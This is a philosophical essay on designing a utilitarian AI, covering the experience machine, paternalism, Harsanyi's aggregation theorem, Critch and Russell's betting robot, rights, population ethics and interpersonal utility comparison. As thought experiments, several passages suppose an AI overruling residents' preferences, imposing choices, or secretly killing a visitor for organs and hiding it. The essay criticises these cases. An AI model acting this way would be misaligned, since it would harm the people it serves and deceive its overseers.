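Boris would also enjoy the machine far more than reality, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could still advise him to choose the machine. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, which weakens the objection.

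A more serious difficulty is that, in this version, Boris loses nothing by living in reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality just in case. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much.

Much of that weight may come from people's attachment to others. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that wanting to keep the people and places one knows is a rational preference, not a bias, a view discussed in Weijers (2019), *There's No Place Like Home*. The last two rows of the table support him, since far more people would enter once their families and friends had gone. This is awkward for Nozick's view that contact with reality matters in itself. It fits better with Moore's view that affection between real people is among the greatest goods.

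In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of participants said they would enter an experience machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. The pleasure pill leaves people in contact with the world, so these answers suggest that many people object more to losing that contact than to artificial pleasure.

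De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes people's reluctance to plug in to risk aversion as well as status quo bias. He also points to users of the virtual world Second Life, who find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users know the world is simulated and meet real people in it, so their enjoyment is poor evidence about life in a tank where someone is alone and deceived.

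### Why a survey cannot settle the dispute

Even if everyone refused the machine, that would not show that reality is valuable in itself. People might value it for what it brings them, as most people value money mainly for what it buys. A better argument is that reality's intrinsic value best explains why so many people care about it. Every other good explanation weakens this argument, and the experiments have provided several.

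Participants also do not always answer the question they are asked. In Weijers's study, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers are about as prone to such mistakes as anyone else. Guido Löhr (2018) found signs of them in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of other people. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, doubts that such cases elicit any intuitions about what is good for a person.

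People's answers may also change as simulations become more familiar. In his 2018 survey, Weijers found that people interested in virtual reality were more likely to say they would enter the machine. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for their number, so some of his findings may be due to chance.

Moore could not have relied on a survey anyway, because he would have been inferring what is desirable from what people desire, as he had accused Mill of doing. A preference utilitarian has more use for these results, since they are imperfect evidence of what people want. But an AI that counted preferences would not need a majority. If 16 people in 100 truly wanted to plug in, it could plug them in and leave the other 84 in reality.

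Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people about a future in which everybody is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this would be a good future to bring about. A preference utilitarian AI would have a strong reason not to build the machine. A hedonistic AI would count people's objections only as distress, which would end once it had connected them.

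### Rawls's grass-counter

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says that people would first look for another explanation, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he enjoys only this and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls concludes that a life centred on counting grass is good for him. Rawls criticized utilitarianism, but he agrees with Harsanyi on this point.

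An AI that maximised wealth would keep a lawn open for a man who wanted to count its grass if he outbid everyone else for the land. A hedonistic AI would weigh his enjoyment like anyone else's. If he felt a strong urge to count grass but got no pleasure from it, the hedonistic AI would place no value on helping him, but a preference utilitarian AI would still value satisfying his wish.

The preference utilitarian AI must accept that an hour of counting grass can be as good for this man as an hour with friends is for someone else. It must also accept that becoming able to love music would not in itself improve his life if his old wishes had been equally strong and equally well satisfied. Many people would pity him, which suggests they think he is missing something.

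For Moore, the man's pleasure has little or no value, because what he enjoys is neither beautiful nor admirable. An AI following Moore would gain nothing by dragging him to concerts he could not appreciate, and would be more likely to neglect him. If it could spend the city's money either on his lawn or on music lessons for people who would come to love music, it would choose the lessons, however much the lawn mattered to him. A theory that ranks states of mind by their worth can therefore give very little weight to people incapable of the best ones.

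In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton gave the main argument for siding with the grass-counter. He argued that what is good for someone must have some connection with what that person would care about if rational and aware, since anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". This explains why a concert isn't good for a man who can never care about music, but it doesn't show that whatever he does care about is good for him. Parfit's suggestion that the best things are both worthwhile and wanted would fit both judgements. On that view, the grass-counter's life is not as good as a life of friendship, but forcing company on him would not improve it.

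### Two mistakes a powerful machine could make

One can think the man is missing something without thinking anyone should interfere. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good against their will. Mill opposed it in *On Liberty* (1859), partly because he thought when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly. He allowed an exception for ignorance. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river.

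A powerful AI could know far more about unsafe bridges than Mill's public did. It might predict that a resident would regret a purchase or enjoy a concert, and telling her so would serve her own preferences. But such knowledge would not show that music is worth having for someone who has heard plenty of it and still does not want it. An AI that overruled her would be relying on its designers' list of goods, and any error in that list would affect everyone.

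Such an error would also be hard to correct. If residents complained about the concert hall, an AI that counted preferences would have evidence of its mistake, but one that counted mental states of intrinsic worth might conclude only that the residents needed better taste. People can often recognise a bad policy by comparing cities that chose differently, which they couldn't do if an AI ran every city on the same list.

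Giving people what they want can also leave them worse off, particularly when the AI has influenced their wants. Vera would not complain from inside the tank, because she would not know she was there. Weijers found in the same exploratory analysis that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to choose the machine. If this finding holds up, some of them may want to escape a condition that doctors could treat. Under Harsanyi's theory, an AI has a reason to offer treatment first, because a request made during depression may not express a true preference. That reason would no longer apply if Vera recovered and still wanted the tank.

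Relying on a possibly mistaken list of valuable mental states generally seems riskier to me than following people's preferences only where people can still object and change course. The case for following preferences is therefore weakest for permanent choices.

Nozick's two-year terms suggest a compromise. The AI could let Vera in for two years, bring her out with her memories of both lives, give her longer than ten hours to think, and ask again. This would delay what she wants, but it would protect her from a mistake she could never discover.

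### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Designers who cannot decide between the theories could give each one a probability and have the AI maximise the expected value across them. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord examine this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). If *p* is the probability that mental states of intrinsic worth are what matters, and 1 − *p* the probability that satisfied preferences are, the scores in the first table give:

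Swimming pool: 70(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 70 − 40*p*

Concert hall: 40(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 40 + 50*p*

The AI builds the hall if *p* is above one third. But this threshold depends on treating one unit of intrinsic worth as equal to one unit of satisfied preference, and neither theory provides a reason to do so. If the designers doubled every number in the last column, the AI would build the hall whenever *p* was above one fifth. If they halved the numbers, *p* would have to be above one half. The designers' choice of scale could therefore change the decision even if their views about both theories stayed the same.

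In *Human Compatible*, Russell doubts that it makes sense to give moral theories probabilities. The probabilities in his own design concern what people prefer, and their behaviour is evidence about that. It is much harder to say what would count as evidence for a moral theory, because Harsanyi and Moore could agree on everything the residents want and feel and still disagree about what their states of mind are worth.

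However, an AI that counts only preferences acts as if *p* were zero, so declining to choose a probability does not avoid the problem. People also seem to act sensibly on moral doubts they cannot quantify. Someone who is unsure whether fish matter morally may stop eating them if she likes vegetables just as much.

Some decisions don't require an exact probability. If Boris would be equally happy in reality and in the machine, and has no preference between them, even a small chance that reality matters is reason enough to choose it. The city could hold a cheap season of free concerts before building anything. If residents came to love music, the two measures would no longer conflict. If they remained bored, the city would have lost little and would know that their preference for the pool was informed, but the AI would still need a rule for deciding whether to respect it.

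## Whether adding is the right way to combine people's interests

Whatever utility measures, a utilitarian AI adds it up across people. For a long time utilitarians gave no real argument for this step. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for everyone it affects, but never explained why. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and the twentieth-century philosopher Richard Hare also took summing for granted, and that Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

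A machine could also combine people's interests by maximising the utility of whoever is worst off, giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, or holding a vote. But a vote ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow also published a proof that, when there are at least three options, no rule based only on people's rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and compare any two options without regard to how people rank the others.

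Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, think it unreasonable to compare two options without considering how people rank others. In an example they repeat, one option gives four children 1,001 toys each, but a fifth child dies a terrible death. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first option. A decision-maker can tell how little the extra toy matters to those four only by considering how they rank other outcomes, such as ones in which one of them dies instead.

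### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem (1955) concerns a fixed group of people and a decision-maker who acts for them. It has three assumptions:

- each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms;
- the decision-maker's preferences satisfy them too;
- if everyone thinks one option at least as good as another, so does the decision-maker, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the decision-maker does as well.

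Economists call the last assumption the Pareto condition. Harsanyi proved that the decision-maker's utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

The proof is short for two people. Each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, and (0.6, 0.3) means an outcome that gives the first person 0.6 and the second 0.3. Suppose that (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are all possible, and that the decision-maker values them at 0, *a* and *b*.

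The decision-maker can value (0.6, 0.3) by comparing it with a gamble that has a 60% chance of (1, 0), a 30% chance of (0, 1) and a 10% chance of (0, 0). The gamble gives the first person an expected utility of 0.6 and the second 0.3, just as the certain outcome does. Both people are indifferent between the two, so the decision-maker must be too. The gamble is worth 0.6*a* + 0.3*b* to the decision-maker, so (0.6, 0.3) is too.

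For (0.8, 0.7), the probabilities would add up to more than 1. But a gamble with a 50% chance of (0.8, 0.7) and a 50% chance of (0, 0) gives the two people expected utilities of 0.4 and 0.35. By the same reasoning, this gamble is worth 0.4*a* + 0.35*b*, so (0.8, 0.7) is worth twice that, or 0.8*a* + 0.7*b*. The weight *a* is positive because (1, 0) is better than (0, 0) for the first person and no worse for the second, and *b* is positive by the same argument with the two people swapped.

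The theorem derives the trade-off between one person's gain and another's loss from rules about risk and unanimity, even though none of those rules is about trading gains against losses. This is why it impresses people who would not have accepted summing on its own.

The weights may still differ. If swapping the two people's utilities never makes an outcome better or worse, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be equally good, so *a* equals *b*. Applying this symmetry requires first choosing a unit for each person's utility. Peitler and Schlag, for example, set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. They then derive an equally weighted sum from axioms, one of which forbids considering who holds which preference.

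Harsanyi also had an argument that builds in equal weights. He imagined an observer choosing between societies, knowing that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chooses. If she maximises her expected utility, she picks the society with the highest average utility, which for a fixed number of people also has the highest sum. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but thought people in that position would choose the society whose worst-off members do best. To reach Rawls's answer, the observer has to give up ordinary decision theory and consider only the worst thing that could happen to her.

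Real people often cannot rank every pair of options, as Berlin and Finnis would expect. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the theorem to such people. They give each person a set of possible utility functions and count her as preferring an option only when all of them agree. They also require that if nobody thinks A is at least as good as B, the decision-maker must not think so either. It follows that for every way of picking one utility function per person, the decision-maker has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked. Adding therefore still works when people are undecided, but the machine ends up with many sums, which may rank the options differently.

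### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility comes from how people rank gambles. A utilitarian wants to add up well-being, and the theorem does not show that this utility is the same as well-being.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. She would then think a guaranteed 25 units of well-being as good as a coin toss between 100 units and nothing, since both have an expected utility of 5.

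| Well-being of the two people | Sum of well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| (36, 36) | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

A machine that followed Harsanyi would choose (36, 36), while one that added up well-being would choose (100, 0). Weymark thought the choice between such scales was arbitrary, because both rank each person's outcomes in the same order when no risk is involved.

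Greaves replies that "well-being" had no settled scale before Harsanyi, so he could not have got it wrong. In her analogy, people agreed which of two cubic packages was bigger but had never settled whether "twice as big" meant twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Similarly, the early utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of the word did not settle by how much. She argues that Harsanyi made the word more precise, as physicists did with "mass" when they decided whether it should include the effect of an object's speed.

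Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states or measuring how fast certain neurons fire. She sees no reason to expect these to track how much a change matters to someone. This is a good reply for a preference utilitarian, but it is less convincing against a hedonist like Rawlette, who thinks pleasures have a felt size of their own. Greaves accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if the word already referred to such a quantity, and she calls her own case against this "somewhat inconclusive".

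Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach and start with the independent measure of well-being that Sen asked for. They assume a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by summing well-being, measured without reference to gambles. They also assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without violating the expected-utility axioms or the Pareto condition. They prove that, under some technical conditions, each person's well-being equals her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

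The square-root example shows why. Suppose the two people can choose between (36, 36) for certain and a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100). Each expects a utility of 6 from the certain outcome and 5 from the toss, so both prefer certainty. But someone who adds up well-being must prefer the toss, because however the coin lands, the total will be 100 instead of 72. A machine that summed this kind of well-being would therefore overrule a unanimous preference.

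Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, and their theorem also allows unequal weights. A hedonist can still avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the Pareto condition and saying that both people are too cautious about their own pleasure. This is consistent, but it is an awkward position for a machine to take when it is supposed to serve those two people.

### When people disagree about the facts

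Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what a shared machine should do when its owners disagree about them, using the colour of a cake as an example. According to Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he later published the result with Critch and Desai.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will share out a cake tomorrow. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. Each knows what the other believes, and neither will change their mind. A robot that always weighted them equally would cut the cake in half, giving each a utility of 20. Both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it stays dry, because each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 =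 27.

Critch and Russell call a robot's policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, judged by each owner's own beliefs. They proved that a robot with such a policy must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Alice gave rain a 90% chance while Bob gave it 10%. If it rains, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake, as if she had won a bet with Bob on the weather.

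This is a problem for an egalitarian, because weights that start equal do not stay equal. If ten independent predictions of this kind all turned out as Alice expected, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times Bob's. People who had poor schooling or unreliable news would tend to lose influence over the machine, although they would need food and medicine as much as before.

Bob favoured this policy and expected to gain from it. But he and Alice can both expect 27 only because they disagree about the weather. One of them will get the whole cake and the other nothing, so their utilities will add up to 30 whatever the weather, compared with 40 if they had shared it. A utilitarian should therefore object to the bet too. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people about their own tastes but not about the facts. A machine that accepted this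 would use its own forecast and cut the cake in half.

Mongin also proved, as Peitler and Schlag report, that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, a decision-maker cannot both respect every unanimous preference and maximise expected utility using a single set of probabilities. I find the argument for using the machine's own forecast stronger when people have no choice but to share the machine. When they can refuse, the betting robot has a practical advantage because both owners prefer it. Critch did this work mainly because countries that cannot agree on a shared AI might race to build rival ones.

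### Fair chances and fair results

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that a decision-maker acting for a whole group should follow the expected-utility axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin call this a serious objection that their own theorem does not resolve.

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, and Alice and Bob would each gain 1 unit of utility from taking it. The table also includes a third option, in which a coin toss decides whether the hospital receives two doses or none. Each pair lists Alice's utility first, then Bob's.

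| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Alice | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Toss a coin for the dose | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Toss a coin for two doses or none | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

Diamond thought that tossing a coin for the dose was better than giving it to Alice, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. A utilitarian machine ranks the two options equally, and would give Alice the dose every time if the toss took any effort. Under the expected-utility axioms, a gamble cannot be worth more than its best possible outcome, and here both outcomes are worth 1.

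Someone who cares about equal results as well as equal chances will prefer the third option to the second, because either both people get the drug or neither does. But Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of a dose under both options, so they are indifferent, and the Pareto condition requires the decision-maker to be indifferent too. Greaves accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the condition when it applies to gambles.

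A utilitarian can reply that people's utilities already reflect fairness. If Bob resents being passed over, losing the dose to favouritism is worse for him than losing it to a coin toss, so the toss gives a higher total. But then fairness matters only if Bob minds. If he has learned to expect nothing, like the girl whose village never sent girls to school, the machine can pass him over without the unfairness lowering the total.

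Designers could give people fair chances with little loss of total utility by having the machine draw lots whenever two options have almost the same total. Making results equal can require a larger sacrifice. A machine that preferred giving two people 10 units of utility each to giving one person 25 and the other none would give up 5 units for equality, and its designers would have to decide how much utility equality is worth.

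Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, trace such problems to the information that adding discards. A machine that keeps only the total cannot work out how much utility each person has. Sen and Williams compare this with a study of national petrol consumption, in which individual petrol tanks do not matter. Averaging has the same problem, because dividing the total by the number of people does not restore the lost information.

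### Rights

The organ case is the standard example of a right that adding up utility seems to leave out. Suppose five patients would each gain 50 units of utility from a transplant, and a healthy visitor who has all the organs the patients need would lose 60 by being killed. Killing the visitor would raise total utility by 190.

Russell answered that such a policy would make everyone insecure. In a city of a million people, a loss of 0.001 each from fear would add up to 1,000, far more than 190. But if the machine hid the killing, nobody would be afraid, and killing would again give the higher total.

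The answer is stronger if it concerns the machine's design rather than the single act. Buyers and regulators will want to know how the machine makes decisions, and they would fear one that took organs whenever it could do so secretly, even if it never got caught. A preference utilitarian can add that people don't want to live among secret killings, and that this preference can count even if they never discover the machine has violated it.

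These replies would protect the visitor in most real cases, but it is strange that his safety depends on how many other people care. On an island of 1,000 people, the same loss of 0.001 each comes to 1, and the machine operates. An ordinary right to life does not get weaker as the population shrinks. Designers would be wise to forbid the machine to kill, but then the visitor would be protected by that rule rather than by adding up utilities.

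In a milder example from Sen and Williams, Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. If B's wish to read it is weaker than A's wish to stop her, the machine will keep it from her. They argue that a strong desire about someone else's reading should not outweigh a weaker desire about one's own. The narrower rule Broome discusses, which counts only what people want on their own behalf, would let B read the book.

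Sen showed in 1970 that cases of this kind also threaten the Pareto condition. Suppose at most one of two people, A and B, can read the book. A would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let B do so. B would most like A to read it, since she thinks it would do him good, and would next prefer to read it herself. If each person decides about his or her own reading, A declines and B reads it, yet both would have preferred A to read it. Anyone who gives people the final say over their own reading must therefore sometimes accept an outcome that everyone likes less than another. So a defender of rights can reject the Pareto condition, the most innocent-looking assumption of Harsanyi's theorem, without finding a mistake in the proof.

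In practice, A and B could agree that he will read the book. A machine that let people waive their rights by agreement would avoid many of these conflicts, but not those where people cannot talk to each other or trust each other to keep a promise.

### Value that belongs to no one person

Harsanyi's theorem adds utilities only across people, and each person's utility can depend on her whole life in any way. Moore's organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts, therefore don't refute this kind of adding when they occur within one life.

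The difficulty comes when a whole includes more than one person. Suppose a friendship between Ann and Ben is worth 20 to Ann and 20 to Ben, but 50 as a whole, as Moore's theory allows. The machine can either bring them together or let each enjoy music alone, worth 22 to each. Adding up what is good for each person gives 40 for the friendship and 44 for the music, so the machine chooses the music. Moore would choose the friendship, because 50 is more than 44.

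The designers could assign the missing 10 to the two friends, 5 each, and the sum would then agree with Moore. But Ann's utility would now include something that is not good for her. A ruler who valued grand monuments could likewise divide the monuments' value among the citizens and call the result a sum of utilities. If designers may do this, a machine with any goal could be described as maximising the sum.

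Whether organic unity rules out adding up people's utilities therefore depends on whether an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. Harsanyi's Pareto condition excludes this possibility, since it requires the decision-maker to be indifferent between two outcomes whenever every person is. Moore's theory allows it, since he thought it could be better for a wicked man to suffer even if nobody benefited. Ross counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a good in itself. Equality is also a value of this kind, because the evenness of (10, 10) is not part of either person's utility of 10.

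Friendship is a weaker example than these, because most of what people value in a friendship seems to be good for one friend or the other. If Ann and Ben both gain less from it than from music, and nobody else gains anything, it is hard to see what the extra 10 could be. A machine that separated two friends would nearly always make at least one of them worse off, and the ordinary sum would include that loss. But Moore's theory does not reduce to a sum over persons, so a machine that maximised mental states of intrinsic worth would need a total for the world as a whole, not only one for each person.

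### Larger and smaller populations

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people will exist whatever the machine does. But many decisions, such as whether to fund fertility treatment or build a city, change who will exist. The option with the highest total utility may then not be the one with the highest average utility.

| Population | Total utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
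| 100,000 people at 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

A machine that maximised the total would choose the second population, whose members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion. According to it, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

The position of zero on the scale did not matter when the population was fixed, but now it does. Zero has to mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If the designers set it one unit higher, the totals become 89,000 and 0, and the machine chooses the smaller population. Some defenders of maximizing the total say that people misjudge the case because they picture the larger population as miserable, when every life in it is by definition worth living. That may explain part of the reaction, but I doubt it explains why a life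 at 90 should be replaceable by ninety-one lives at 1.

Maximising the average avoids this but has worse results. It ranks one person at 91 above a thousand people at 90. It can also favour creating terrible lives. Suppose the machine could add either 1,000 people at 80 or 10 people in agony at −100 to the 1,000 people at 90. The first addition lowers the average to 85 and the second only to about 88, so the machine would add the people in agony. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Harsanyi's imagined observer would also choose by the average if the societies differed in size, since she assumes that she will be someone in whichever society she chooses.

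In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that a better formula will not remove such problems. He uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed in 2000 that anyone who ranks all possible populations must accept at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. These include the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, and the conclusion that, of two populations of the same size, the one with less happiness and less equality can be better.

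A simpler theorem of Arrhenius's shows how the contradiction arises. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Population | Total | Average | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 90 | 90,000 | 90 | |
| 1,000 people at 91 and 99,000 at 1 | 190,000 | 1.9 | No worse: the first 1,000 gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 | At least as good: equal, with a higher total and average |
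| 100,000 people at 4 | 400,000 | 4 | Better: everyone gains |

Each step looks reasonable, but together they imply that 100,000 people at 4 is better than 1,000 people at 90. Most people also believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, so they have to give up either that belief or one of the steps.

Eckersley thinks the problem already affects systems that help allocate doctors' time, assess the risk that defendants pose or choose military targets, because these trade some people's lives and welfare against others'. He overstates how directly the theorems apply, because they are about ranking populations of different sizes. A system has to do that if it sets a health service's budget for fertility treatment, but not if it decides which of two existing patients to treat first.

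Learning from people does not solve the problem either. If a machine turns human judgements into one complete ranking, the ranking must break one of the conditions, whoever supplied the judgements. Eckersley also warns that learning from people alive today may give them control over what happens to later generations. A machine of Russell's design, which counts future people only as far as its model of human preferences includes them, would face the same choice.

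He himself proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should not have a complete ranking of populations. A machine could treat some pairs of populations as impossible to compare, or give a 70% probability that one is better and 30% that the other is. He proves that, on the first approach, one uncertain comparison is never enough to break such a cycle. If the machine treated every step in the table as certain, it would also have to treat it as certain that the last population is better than the first. To leave the claim about very happy populations uncertain, it would also have to treat one of the steps as uncertain, such as the claim that adding 99,000 people at 1 leaves things no worse.

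A machine that cannot compare two options still has to do something. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Waiting also affects who will be born. Asking a person is safer, but only if she sees where a series of decisions leads. A supervisor who approved each row of the table in turn because each step seemed reasonable, without comparing later rows with the first, would have led the machine to the Repugnant Conclusion.

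## Whether different people's utilities can be measured on one scale

A machine needs a common unit to add up different people's utilities, and neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles nor Harsanyi's theorem provides one.

*Human Compatible* uses pinpricks and lollipops to illustrate the difficulty. Alice might value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or she might value them at −1,000 and +1,000. Either way, she would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so we can't tell from her choices which pair of numbers is right. But if a machine has one lollipop to give away and Bob values it at 10, the lollipop should go to Bob if Alice values it at 1 and to Alice if she values it at 1,000.

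The economist William Stanley Jevons thought in 1871 that nobody could ever compare the strength of different people's feelings. If one person were a thousand times more sensitive than another, but to everything in the same proportion, the two would still behave alike. He concluded that "no common denominator of feeling is possible". Kenneth Arrow went further and held that comparing people's utilities has no meaning.

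Jevons questions whether people can know how Alice's utility compares with Bob's, while Arrow questions whether there is any fact to know. A hedonist can reply to Arrow that Alice's pain feels a certain way whether or not anyone can measure it. A reply is harder for a preference utilitarian, because a preference ranks options and gambles, and it is not obvious what fact would make Alice's preference stronger than Bob's.

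### Harsanyi's similarity postulate

Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, started from the fact that people compare different people's utilities all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. They may judge badly, but they can't let everyone go hungry because of philosophical doubts about whether such comparisons are possible.

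People compare different people's utilities by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes, education, background and psychological make-up. They can go wrong by judging from their own tastes. For example, someone who hates seafood may underestimate how much a fish lover enjoys fish. Harsanyi thought sensible people seldom make such an obvious mistake, though they sometimes make subtler ones of the same kind. He thought that once people have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on, they can reasonably assume that others' basic reactions are much like their own. He called this assumption the similarity postulate.

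He admitted that no observation could confirm it. But evidence always fits many hypotheses, and scientists choose between them partly by preferring the simpler or less arbitrary one. If two people behave alike after we allow for every known difference, it would be arbitrary to suppose that one feels a thousand times more than the other.

Harsanyi also pointed out that people already rely on this postulate when they believe that others have feelings at all. If only one person were conscious and everyone else were a mindless robot, the world would look exactly the same. He thought it illogical to use the postulate to reject that possibility but refuse to use it to compare how much two people enjoy a good dinner.

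This is a strong reply to Jevons's factor of a thousand, but it does not prove that people's scales are equal. People differ in height, eyesight and most other measurable traits, so it would be surprising if they all had exactly the same capacity for feeling. Rough similarity is still enough for many decisions. If a treatment would spare Alice a year of pain or Bob a day of the same pain, Bob would have to be more than 365 times as sensitive for the machine to choose him. If it would spare Alice twelve months or Bob eleven, a small difference in sensitivity could change the choice.

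Some differences in how people feel pain are easy to allow for. A pinprick in the hand did not hurt the leprosy patients whom Paul Brand treated, because they had lost feeling there. It is harder to compare Bob and Alice if Bob complains more about the same injury, because he may feel more pain or he may come from a family that complains more.

### What brains and behaviour can add

Russell is less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow, partly because scientists can now measure things that Jevons could not, such as dopamine levels and the activity of neurons involved in pleasure and pain. If Alice's and Bob's brains respond almost identically to a lollipop, and both of them smile and smack their lips, Russell thinks it would be odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand times as much as the other.

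This evidence supports the similarity postulate but also relies on it. Researchers learn what a pattern of brain activity means largely by asking people how they feel. To conclude that the same pattern means the same pleasure in Alice and Bob, they have to assume that brain activity corresponds to feeling in the same way in both. People's shared biology makes this assumption reasonable when two scans match. The assumption is less useful when the scans differ, since 20% more dopamine need not mean 20% more pleasure. Scans are also of little use for measuring preferences that don't depend much on present feelings, such as a mother's wish for her child to do well after her death.

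Russell suggests that machines start with broad beliefs about how much people's scales differ and refine them by observation. He suspects that the differences are usually not very large. But suppose a machine assigns a 50% probability to Alice's values being ±1 and 50% to their being ±1,000, and then observes her give up a lollipop to avoid a pinprick. Both hypotheses predict this choice, so the probabilities stay at 50% even after a million such choices.

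A scream from Alice might change the probabilities the machine assigns to the two scales. If the scales start out equally likely, and the machine treats a scream as nine times as likely on the larger one, a single scream raises the probability of the larger scale to 90%. But the machine could not have learned the figure of nine from choices alone. It needs an assumption about how strong feelings affect behavior, and the similarity postulate is the obvious one to use.

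Broad beliefs about people's scales can also cause unfairness. If the machine gives each person a 1% chance of having a scale 1,000 times larger than normal, everyone has an expected weight of about 11. This is harmless while everyone's weight is the same. But if the machine becomes convinced from brain scans that Alice's scale is normal, her weight falls to 1, while Bob, who hasn't been scanned, still has a weight of about 11.

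How a machine asks people about their values may also affect what it finds. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future count for more than the present, to infinity, which makes it count for nothing. Baum attributes much of this variation to differences in how the studies measured the rates. If researchers cannot agree on how one person weighs this year against next, they will find it harder still to compare different people's utilities.

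### Time and other common units

Russell also suggests comparing pinpricks and lollipops with something everyone has, such as time. A machine could ask how many extra minutes people would wait in an airport departure lounge to avoid a pinprick. Time is fairer than money in one respect, because everyone has roughly the same amount, so the rich can't outbid the poor.

But suppose Alice would wait five minutes to avoid a pinprick and Bob would wait ten. Bob may mind pinpricks twice as much as Alice, or he may mind waiting half as much. The machine can rule out the second explanation only by assuming that a minute's wait is equally bad for both of them.

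In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call people's utilities comparable if some change, such as an extra loaf of bread, always raises each person's utility by the same amount. For something to serve as this common unit, everyone must want more of it, and adding the same amount of it to two options must never reverse anyone's preference between them. Time can fail the second requirement, because someone with one free hour may prefer a short film to a long one, but prefer the long one if she has two more hours.

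A group has no common unit if its members' wishes conflict so much that no change would please everyone, because nothing can then satisfy the first condition. When a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses only comparisons in that unit, treats people alike and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must add up utilities. They quote Arrow as asking in 1987, "What are those objects we are adding up?" He said he would like to be a utilitarian but did not know where the utilities came from, and their result partly answers him.

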